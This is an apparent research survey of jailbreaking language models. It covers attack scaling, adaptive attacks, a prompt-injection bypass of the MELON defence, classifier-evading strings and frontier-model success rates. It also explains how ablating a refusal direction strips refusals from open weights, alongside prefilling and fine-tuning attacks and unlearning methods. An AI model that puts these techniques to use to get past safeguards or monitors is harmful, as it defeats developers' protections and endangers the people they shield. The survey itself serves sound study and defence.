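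Hughes and colleagues found that their curves roughly followed a power law, $-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$, where ASR is the attack success rate and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. This was puzzling because the formula above implies that $-\log(\text{ASR})$ for any single request should shrink exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained the discrepancy in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). The attack breaks easy requests early, so the later part of the curve depends on the hard ones. The curve for all requests together follows a power law with exponent $b$ only if the number of requests with per-try success rate $p$ varies as $p^{b-1}$ for $p$ near zero. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law, and it also lacked this tail of very hard requests, since the attack broke every request within the budget.

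In September 2026, Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* found that the share of requests still unbroken after repeated tries did not follow a fixed power law. On small Qwen models, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli's model instead treats the logarithm of the per-try success rate as roughly normally distributed across requests, which makes extremely hard requests rarer than a power law requires. Biroli fitted both models to the first 100 tries and used them to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. The power law's predictions were off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the language model and how the judges defined harm, while those of Biroli's model were off by a factor of at most about 1.2.

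Earlier work had reported that the power law becomes exponential at large $N$. Biroli attributes this to small test sets. Once only the hardest request is left, the curve depends on that request alone, and any single request behaves exponentially. The change came at a smaller $N$ in smaller random subsets of the 400 requests, as this explanation predicts.

The study covered only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of its experiments added noise to the model's numerical input rather than changing letters. Its main judge was also poor. In a human check, only 14% of the answers it flagged on one model were harmful. But the exponent also drifted under a stricter judge. Hughes and colleagues had seen a hint of this drift, since their power-law forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually worked best. A developer who extrapolates a power law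 from a small test may therefore underestimate how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

Averages per try can also mislead developers by hiding how failures are spread across requests. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that stopped 99.8% of tries and a separate classifier that stopped 95.6%. With 100 tries at each of 100 requests, the first defence failed at least once on 12 requests and the classifier on 10. The classifier probably failed repeatedly on the same few requests, while the first defence's much rarer failures were spread more thinly. In the first defence, the model judged each request as part of generating its answer, so each try gave it a new chance to misjudge.

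### Comparing the methods

| | GCG | PAIR and TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed for the search | Weights of at least one model | Chat access | Chat access |
| Cost per request | About 256,000 model queries | Up to 90 queries (PAIR) | Often 100, sometimes 10,000 |
| Readability | A plain request with a mostly meaningless string | Ordinary prose | A garbled but legible request |
| Reuse of a successful prompt | Can work across requests and models | Can work across models | About 20% when repeated on the same model |

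GCG's demanding search is less of an obstacle than it looks, because an attacker can run it privately and then use one string for many requests. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that transfer is a major vulnerability because anyone can optimise a universal jailbreak on an open model and try it elsewhere, whereas no black-box method could generate one for large frontier models. Mehrotra and colleagues note that a filter can catch GCG's strings by measuring how improbable the text is, which doesn't work on the fluent prompts from PAIR and TAP. PAIR and TAP also produce more varied prompts, with Xu and colleagues counting more than 100 variants per goal for each, compared with fewer than ten for GCG.

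Readable prompts may also transfer better. Of the PAIR prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG strings. On GPT-3.5, however, GCG was slightly ahead, at 57% to 52%. Chao and colleagues optimised each GCG string for one request, which probably explains much of the difference between their 4% and the 34.5% that Zou and colleagues reported. The two teams' results also differed when they tested GCG on the same model they had used for the search. For strings optimised on a single request, its success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 56% in one paper and 2% in the other, though the papers used different requests and judges.

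### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that only adaptive attacks can test a defence properly. Most developers had instead tested their defences with a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or with a general method such as GCG that they had not adjusted. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their searches to each one. Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

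One of their cases shows how much it helps an attacker to know the defence. MELON protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads while working for a user. It runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the model takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to hidden instructions. A search given no information about this design succeeded 76% of the time. When given a full description, the search soon found instructions to behave innocently whenever the task was to summarise, and success rose to 95%.

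Passing a fixed set of attack prompts is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Developers often train or tune on published attacks, so a low success rate for similar prompts may show only that the defence blocks prompts of that form, as was apparently the case with Claude v1.3 and role-play templates. An attacker who sees those prompts fail will write different ones.

Circuit Breakers is a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it starts to produce harmful text. How often it fails depends heavily on the attack. Best-of-N, which takes no account of the defence, succeeded on 52% of requests. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% with an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites another team that reached 100% on both released models after making three changes to an attack from the original Circuit Breakers evaluation.

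Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on computing power, so their results show that the defences can fail but not how much effort an ordinary attacker would need. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. They tested only two of the 12 defences against jailbreaks and the rest against prompt injection. Automated search also cannot yet replace people. On a subset of the tests, the team's search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because more than 500 people took part in the competition, but it shows that a defence can withstand a strong automated attack and still fail against a person. Nasr and colleagues found current gradient attacks especially unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

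They describe the same pattern in other areas of machine learning security, where researchers have repeatedly broken published defences with variants of known attacks. They include six papers on unlearning among their examples.

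## How much do jailbreaks achieve against the models of 2026?

Encoding a harmful request in Base64 worked about a third of the time on GPT-4 in 2023, but such simple disguises now almost never work on leading models. Attackers can still succeed by rewriting a request in ordinary language until the model accepts it, though only for a small share of requests.

### Which techniques still work

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests on topics ranging from fraud to malware. Open-weight models with their refusals removed wrote the attack prompts without human help. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed every answer that the attack's own scorer had flagged, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed.

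| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (branching search) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The fixed disguises included Base64, ciphers, splitting the request into pieces, and DAN-style role-play. They produced only 80 jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 17 of Fable 5, in about 47,000 attempts on each. The PAIR figures are less comparable than the others because the attack covered a different subset of the topics for each model.

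The successful attacks took little effort. The attacker models had 27 to 32 billion parameters and ran on local hardware, and TAP stopped after three rounds. Roughly half of its successes against the two Fable models came in the first round. Each later round added fewer, so a patient attacker gains less from this kind of search than from Best-of-N's repeated sampling.

Newer models are not always harder to break. A single persuasive rewrite rarely worked on Fable 5, but against Fable 5.1 it worked almost as often as a full TAP search. Part of that increase may come from the newer attacker model Franco used against Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker can't explain every change between the two versions, because TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco considers the direction of the overall change more reliable than its size.

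The models also differ in which topics they are weakest on. Averaged over TAP and the persuasive rewrite, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded for 21.9% of requests about developing software exploits, while attacks on the two Fable models succeeded for none. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, with a 45.6% attack success rate, and Fable 5 on misinformation, with 21.7%.

The attacks' low success rates on Fable 5 partly reflect how often it gave no answer. It returned an empty response to 44% of the TAP and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that drew an answer, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. The persuasive rewrite's success rate still differed clearly between models, at 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. These comparisons are inexact because each model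 answered a different set of prompts, and Fable 5 may have answered mainly the milder ones.

OpenAI also reports progress, with GPT-6 Astra refusing 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Path to Astra*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to break earlier GPT models. If the 91.5% comes from a similar set, the choice of prompts accounts for part of the improvement. But half of the prompts in the system card's tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training, so learning to recognise familiar attacks doesn't fully explain Astra's high refusal rates there. Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive multi-turn attackers, which OpenAI had also kept out of training.

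### The model and the system around it

In commercial services, companies supplement the model's own refusals with classifiers, separate AI models that read the exchange and can block it. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without these production safeguards, so its results describe the model alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

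Franco's results may describe something between the bare model and the full system. Franco did not set out to model production filters, but queried the models through a commercial gateway where some filters may have been active. Anthropic has described classifiers that accompany Fable 5 and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. If these were running, they could explain some of the empty responses and the near-zero success rates on cybersecurity requests.

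The best direct evidence on filters comes from an Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It combined 28 jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology prompts and tested them on three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For most of the jailbreaks, the latest classifier blocked nearly every exchange, but some elaborate ciphers got 52% to 92% of exchanges past it. Ciphers are therefore more effective than Franco's results suggest, at least against filters on these older models.

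The strongest attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got 92% to 100% of exchanges past the classifier. It uses only the system's responses to search automatically for a string that misleads the classifier when placed before the attacker's question, which stays unchanged. Zhu and colleagues counted every exchange that the classifier didn't block. Some of these may have ended with the model refusing, so the attacker may not always have received harmful help.

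Filters of this kind stop most known jailbreaks, including many that experts wrote to defeat them, but a well-resourced attacker can search for an input that gets through.

### The jailbreak tax

An attacker who gets an answer still needs it to be correct. A model that has to decode a cipher, stay in character and solve a hard problem at once may do the last of these badly. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax:

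$$\text{tax} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy without it}}$$

If a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%.

Accuracy is hard to measure on truly dangerous requests, because graders would need correct answers to them. Researchers therefore apply the jailbreak to questions with known answers. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues used this approach to formalise the tax and measure it for eight attacks on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics and WMDP biology questions. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, the tax ranged from almost nothing for many-shot prompting and fine-tuning to more than 90% for PAIR and TAP. Those two attacks rewrite the question, which may change or remove details needed for a correct answer.

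In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the tax persists in stronger models. They ran 28 jailbreaks on each of five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which they also tested at its maximum reasoning effort. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the rest used techniques such as role-play and adversarial strings. Most of the 28 came from people who had attacked Anthropic's deployed safeguards rather than from academic papers.

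The questions came from five multiple-choice science tests, used as harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the model to reason and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They did the same when measuring accuracy without a jailbreak. The table shows the weakest and strongest models' accuracy without a jailbreak and their average accuracy across all the jailbreaks.

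| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| Virology problems | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| DNA cloning problems | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

The average tax fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. In absolute terms, the loss fell from 20.4 percentage points to 7.1. Most of the remaining loss comes from the cloning questions. On the other four tests, Opus 4.6 lost about 3 points on average. The cloning questions are long, and a typical jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens to the prompt.

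For role-play and other jailbreaks that leave the question readable, the jailbreak tax dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model, Sonnet 4, and then stayed below 10%. GCG strings barely reduced any model's accuracy. The tax on complex ciphers fell more gradually as models got better at decoding them, and for a few ciphers it remained high even on the strongest models. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% at maximum effort. Zhu and colleagues found no trade-off between how thoroughly a string fooled the classifier and how good the answers were.

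Jailbreaks may still lower a model's performance on tasks with many steps. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 that had not been safety-trained to refuse carried out biology research tasks using tools and helper agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average. Some of that loss may come from how the team adapted the attacks, which originally targeted single prompts. The agents also repeatedly stopped using the cipher, so a monitor could have caught many of them.

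Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. This is sound advice for the attacks they tested, although they studied only Claude models and assumed that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. But they did not test PAIR or TAP, which had the highest tax in 2025 and are among the attacks that worked best on Franco's models. It is therefore an open question whether answers obtained by rewriting have become as reliable as those obtained by other attacks, and this matters for estimating the present danger.

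### Why published success rates are hard to compare

TAP broke Opus 4.8 on 8.5% of Franco's requests, and GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The two figures are not comparable, because Franco covered ten areas of harm and gave the attacker a whole search for each request, while OpenAI tested only cybersecurity and measured refusals. Yet 20 of the 28 earlier evaluations and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed assessed attacks by success rate alone.

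The choice of requests can change the result of a jailbreak test. For its GPT-5.2 tests, OpenAI started with the examples from StrongREJECT, which is both a set of harmful requests and a grading method. It removed the examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. The harder set that remained was better at distinguishing between new models, but scores on it can't be compared with scores on the full set.

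In October, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of attempts and the choice of judge affect jailbreak success rates in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests. In their main test on Vicuna, a rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests and a layered role-play attack on 32%, but the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 answers and the role-play attack only one. When both were allowed up to five answers, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the role-play attack's rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

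In their simplest experiment, they sent the 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat without a jailbreak and judged the answers in three ways. The keyword check looked only for stock refusal phrases, the trained classifier estimated how risky an answer was, and Qwen3-30B applied StrongREJECT's grading rules.

| Judge | Success with 1 try per request | Success with 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | 0% | 100% |
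| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's rules | 0% | 50% |

An evaluator could thus report anything from 0% to 100% for the same model and the same requests. Some answers that passed the keyword check were incoherent text that merely lacked a refusal phrase. The 50% figure may also be inflated, because a judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of answers would produce a rate of about 50% after 100 tries per request if its errors were independent. An informal manual review put the rate at about 42%, which suggests that most of the successes were real.

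The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking of attacks. Translating requests into rare languages was the most successful of the eight attacks under the keyword check, at 96.0%, and the least successful under Qwen3-30B, at 2.7%. Of 50 final answers reviewed from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was consistently stricter than the others. The layered role-play attack had a success rate of zero under the trained classifier and 37.3% under Qwen3-30B.

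Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six widely used judges with human labels on two sets of answers, using the same underlying model for every judge that needed one. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer addresses each, did best. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attempts as successful. StrongREJECT came second on both sets. Mu used English answers from older models, so these error rates may not hold for the models of 2026.

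A judge can agree with people on most answers and still make serious errors. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, where 73 of 330 answers were real jailbreaks. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 answers, of which 30 (more than a third) were false alarms, and missed 18 real jailbreaks. These errors partly cancelled out, so the jailbreak success rate it reported, 26%, was close to the true rate of 22%.

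People also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Mu counted partly successful answers, which raises the reported success rates. Franco found that roughly a fifth of confirmed jailbreaks opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful material, so a judge that reads only the opening would miss them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is, and OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common rating system.

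Comparisons within one study are safer because the requests and judges stay the same, but their results can still depend on the judging rule. When Franco counted an answer as harmful if at least one of the five judges did, the combined rate for TAP and persuasion on Opus 4.8 was 10.39%. Requiring all five to agree reduced it to 1.37%. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models under every rule. Opus 4.8 looked weaker than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, but stronger when three or more were required.

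## What do refusal training and unlearning change inside a model?

Success rates measure how often an attack works but do not explain why. To find out why, researchers compare a model before and after training, or change its activations while it runs and observe how its answers change. Both methods require access to the weights, so the evidence comes from open-weight models, mostly released in 2023 and 2024.

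### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found, in each one, a single direction in the residual stream that controls whether the model refuses.

They found it with difference-in-means, which Ball and colleagues also used. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations between the instruction and the answer. The tokens there come from a fixed template that marks whose turn it is to speak, so they are the same in every chat. The direction $r$ is the average activation for the harmful instructions minus the average for the harmless ones.

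Averaging cancels most of the differences between instructions, such as topic, and leaves what the harmful ones have in common. This gives one candidate direction for each template token at each layer. The team used 32 further instructions of each kind to choose a direction that stopped refusals when removed, caused them when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible.

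To remove a direction, they used directional ablation. Let $\hat{r}$ be $r$ scaled to length one, and let $x$ be an activation. The model continues with

$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r}^\top x)$$

The number $\hat{r}^\top x$ measures how far $x$ extends along the direction $\hat{r}$. Subtracting that much of $\hat{r}$ from $x$ removes this component and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. In two dimensions, if $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 10)$, then $\hat{r}^\top x = 11$ and $x' = (-1.6, 1.2)$. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token so that no later layer could put the component back.

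The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and ablation largely disabled these refusals. Adding $r$ to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. These two interventions show that the direction helps to cause refusal. The difference between two averages could not show this alone, because it could be a by-product of refusal.

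Someone with the weights can make the change permanent by applying the same projection to every matrix that writes to the residual stream. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this cost less than $5 and, unlike fine-tuning attacks, required no examples of harmful answers. It also left the model's knowledge almost intact. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 79.9% before the edit and 79.8% after. But scores consistently dropped on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories, topics close to those that models learn to refuse.

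The edit's effect depended on the model and its standing instructions. An edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without its developer's default instructions, but only 22.6% with them. For an edited Qwen 7B, the figures were 74.8% without them and 79.2% with them. Llama 2's default instructions include explicit safety guidelines, although further tests suggested that their content did not fully explain the difference. Removing one direction therefore doesn't disable every source of safe behaviour, but an attacker who has the weights can leave the standing instructions out.

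The refusal direction also helps explain why GCG strings work. Arditi and colleagues took one such string for Qwen 1.8B and ran 128 harmful instructions through the model alone, with that string, and with a random string of the same length. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the instructions were alone or with the random string. With the GCG string, the activations looked much like those for harmless instructions. The researchers traced this change to attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally took information from the harmful instruction, but with the GCG string they took it from the string instead.

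A prompt can therefore do some of what directional ablation does, without access to the activations. This result comes from one string on one small model, but it agrees with what Ball and colleagues found, that strings which push activations further from the refusal direction work on more requests.

### Is there only one direction?

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what the direction represents. Their harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused, so the direction could represent harm or danger as easily as refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the method to the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B but sorts prompts by whether the model refused them. This comes closer to isolating refusal, although refused prompts will still tend to be more harmful than the rest.

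*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations. The harmfulness direction was at the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction was at the template tokens that follow. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing even though its activations still represented the request as harmful.

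Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a small model on an artificial language in which each request combines a task with an object, because a task like "design" is harmless for a bicycle but not for a bomb. They repeated parts of the analysis on Llama models. Let $\Delta W$ be the change that safety training makes to a layer's weights. $\Delta W$ strongly affected the activations of unsafe requests and had almost no effect on those of safe ones, so the two groups moved apart. Successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe requests, and $\Delta W$ barely affected these activations.

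They also tested whether this change causes refusal by replacing the weights with $W + \alpha \Delta W$. Setting $\alpha$ above 1, which exaggerates what safety training did, made models trained with the weakest method they studied more robust to jailbreaks without harming performance on safe requests.

Both results can be true because Jain and colleagues measured the overall distance between activations, while Zhao and colleagues isolated one direction at one position. A jailbroken request can be close to safe requests overall and still differ from them along the harmfulness direction.

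Later work also disputes that refusal depends on one direction. *Minionese* describes experiments by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions, each containing infinitely many that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, of tasks the model cannot do and of requests that are too vague. The directions differed, with the safety-related ones more like each other than like the rest. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and needlessly refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features shared by all kinds of refusal, with other features specific to each kind shaping how the refusal is worded. Ablation also left some components of refusal in place.

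These findings correct the original claim that a model has only one refusal direction. The experiment could not have established that, because difference-in-means always returns exactly one direction, however many there are. It did show that removing one direction is often enough to stop a model from refusing, so an attacker often doesn't need to find the others.

### Why safety training is shallow

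Safety training also has an uneven effect over the course of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and measured how much the two versions disagreed about each next token. For an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$, the disagreement at position $k$ is

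$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. The disagreement was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

Changing only the opening of an answer can easily produce a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. Qi and colleagues forced the base models, which had no safety training, to begin their answers with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had learned in pretraining that text that opens by declining to help rarely goes on to help.

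Standard training does little to teach a model anything deeper than an opening refusal. People who write example answers do not naturally start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. When training instead scores the model's own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so little is left to penalise.

This explains why forcing a compliant opening defeats safety training. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first tokens of the model's answer, which requires a service that permits it or software the attacker controls. The model then continues from a point in the answer that safety training hardly affected. As Qi and colleagues forced more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack's success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. Prefix injection and GCG exploit the same weakness less directly. The measurements also support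 Wei and colleagues' inference that the start of an answer affects whether a model goes on to refuse.

Fine-tuning attacks also act mainly on the first few tokens of a response. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the probabilities of these tokens changed most. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. An attacker can undo safety training this quickly because the training changes little beyond the first few tokens.

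Later work narrows what "shallow" means. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers. The activations at that marker clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation improved as the answer got longer. The activations at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. The models could thus still detect harm deep into an answer, but safety training had not taught them to stop there.

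How shallow the change is also depends on the training method. Qi and colleagues made models more robust to several attacks by training them on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presented its training examples in planned stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful answer, its measure of how strongly training suppresses the text was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under the standard method. The models also resisted forced openings better.

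### Unlearning by disrupting activations

Refusal training leaves a model able to produce the harmful answer, so unlearning methods try to change that ability itself. RMU works on the activations at one chosen layer. Before training, Li and colleagues drew a random vector $u$ of length one and kept it fixed. Let $a_\theta(t)$ be the activation of the model in training at token $t$, and $a_0(t)$ that of the original model. RMU has one loss for the forget set $F$ and one for the retain set $R$:

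$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in F}\,\|a_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in R}\,\|a_\theta(t) - a_0(t)\|^2$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain loss. The forget loss pushes the activations on hazardous text towards $c\,u$, a large, meaningless vector that is the same for all hazardous text. The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Li and colleagues had found that later layers have difficulty processing very large activations from an early layer, so the model can no longer process hazardous text properly after that layer.

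Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. The weights of all later layers don't change, so any knowledge of biology or cybersecurity stored in them remains.

RMU also cannot precisely separate hazardous knowledge from related harmless knowledge. Its retain set was general Wikipedia text, which provided little information about the boundary between the two. Zephyr-7B kept most of its general knowledge but lost introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material.

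Representation rerouting, the training method behind the Circuit Breakers defence, adapts RMU from hazardous topics to harmful answers in general. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found RMU's random target unnecessary. The loss is instead the cosine similarity between the new and original activations on harmful answers, with negative values counted as zero, so training turns the activations until they are at right angles to the originals. A second loss, much like RMU's, preserves the model's behaviour on harmless text. The researchers removed the harmful requests from many training examples because a request would have triggered the model's existing refusal before the harmful activations appeared.

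The protection can thus act after the model has begun a harmful answer, when ordinary safety training has little effect. In their tests on Llama 3 8B, it cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 84.9% to 3.3%, but Nasr and colleagues later broke the defence with an adaptive attack.

### Unlearning by lowering probabilities

Other methods ignore the activations and work on the model's output. Ordinary training raises the probability of the training text, and gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set. It minimises

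$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$. This loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. Training keeps pushing on an answer long after the model has stopped giving it, and the damage spreads. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. The model's general ability quickly drops to almost nothing, and it writes gibberish.

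Gradient difference adds an ordinary training loss on the retain set, so the model keeps training on the material it should retain while it unlearns the rest. But the gradient ascent term still has no lower limit. When Zhang and colleagues used this combination to unlearn a small set of facts, forgetting was best after six updates and then got sharply worse. A developer would have to stop at the right moment, and the researchers found no pattern that predicts when that is.

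NPO removes the cause of the collapse. It starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common safety-training method that teaches a model to favour a preferred answer over a rejected one. NPO treats each forget-set answer as rejected and drops the preferred answer. With $\pi_0$ as the original model and $\beta$ as a positive constant, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

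This can never fall below zero. Its relation to gradient ascent is clearest in the updates, which are the same except that NPO multiplies each example's contribution by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_0^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models are identical, so $w = 1$ and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. Suppose training then cuts an answer's probability to a hundredth of its original value. With $\beta = 1$ the weight is about 0.02, so training almost stops lowering that answer's probability. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is still 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

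They tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. Since no real text mentions these authors, the team could compare unlearned models with one that had never seen the forget set, the data to be unlearned. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that came statistically close to that comparison model while preserving most of the model's general ability. When asked about a forgotten author, the NPO model gave a fluent answer in the usual format but with the wrong facts.

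A wrong answer is more natural than gibberish, but it doesn't prove that the model has lost the facts. NPO's forget loss depends only on the probability of particular answers, so a model can achieve a low loss while the facts remain in its weights. NPO may also harm a model's general abilities more when used on hazardous topics than on invented authors. When Łucki and colleagues applied it to WMDP biology and cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 52.1%, while with RMU it fell to 57.1%.

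ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) gives training a definite target for what the model should write instead. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, ran the original model on hazardous text with two different introductions, one attributing the text to an expert and one to a novice. They then computed new probabilities for each next token $v$:

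$$P_{\text{target}}(v) \propto P(v)\left(\frac{P(v \mid \text{novice})}{P(v \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

If a token is four times as likely after the expert introduction and $\eta = 1$, its weight falls to a quarter of its original value. Training adjusts the early layers until the model matches these targets without any introduction. Additional loss terms preserve the model's other knowledge and, in smaller models, its fluency.

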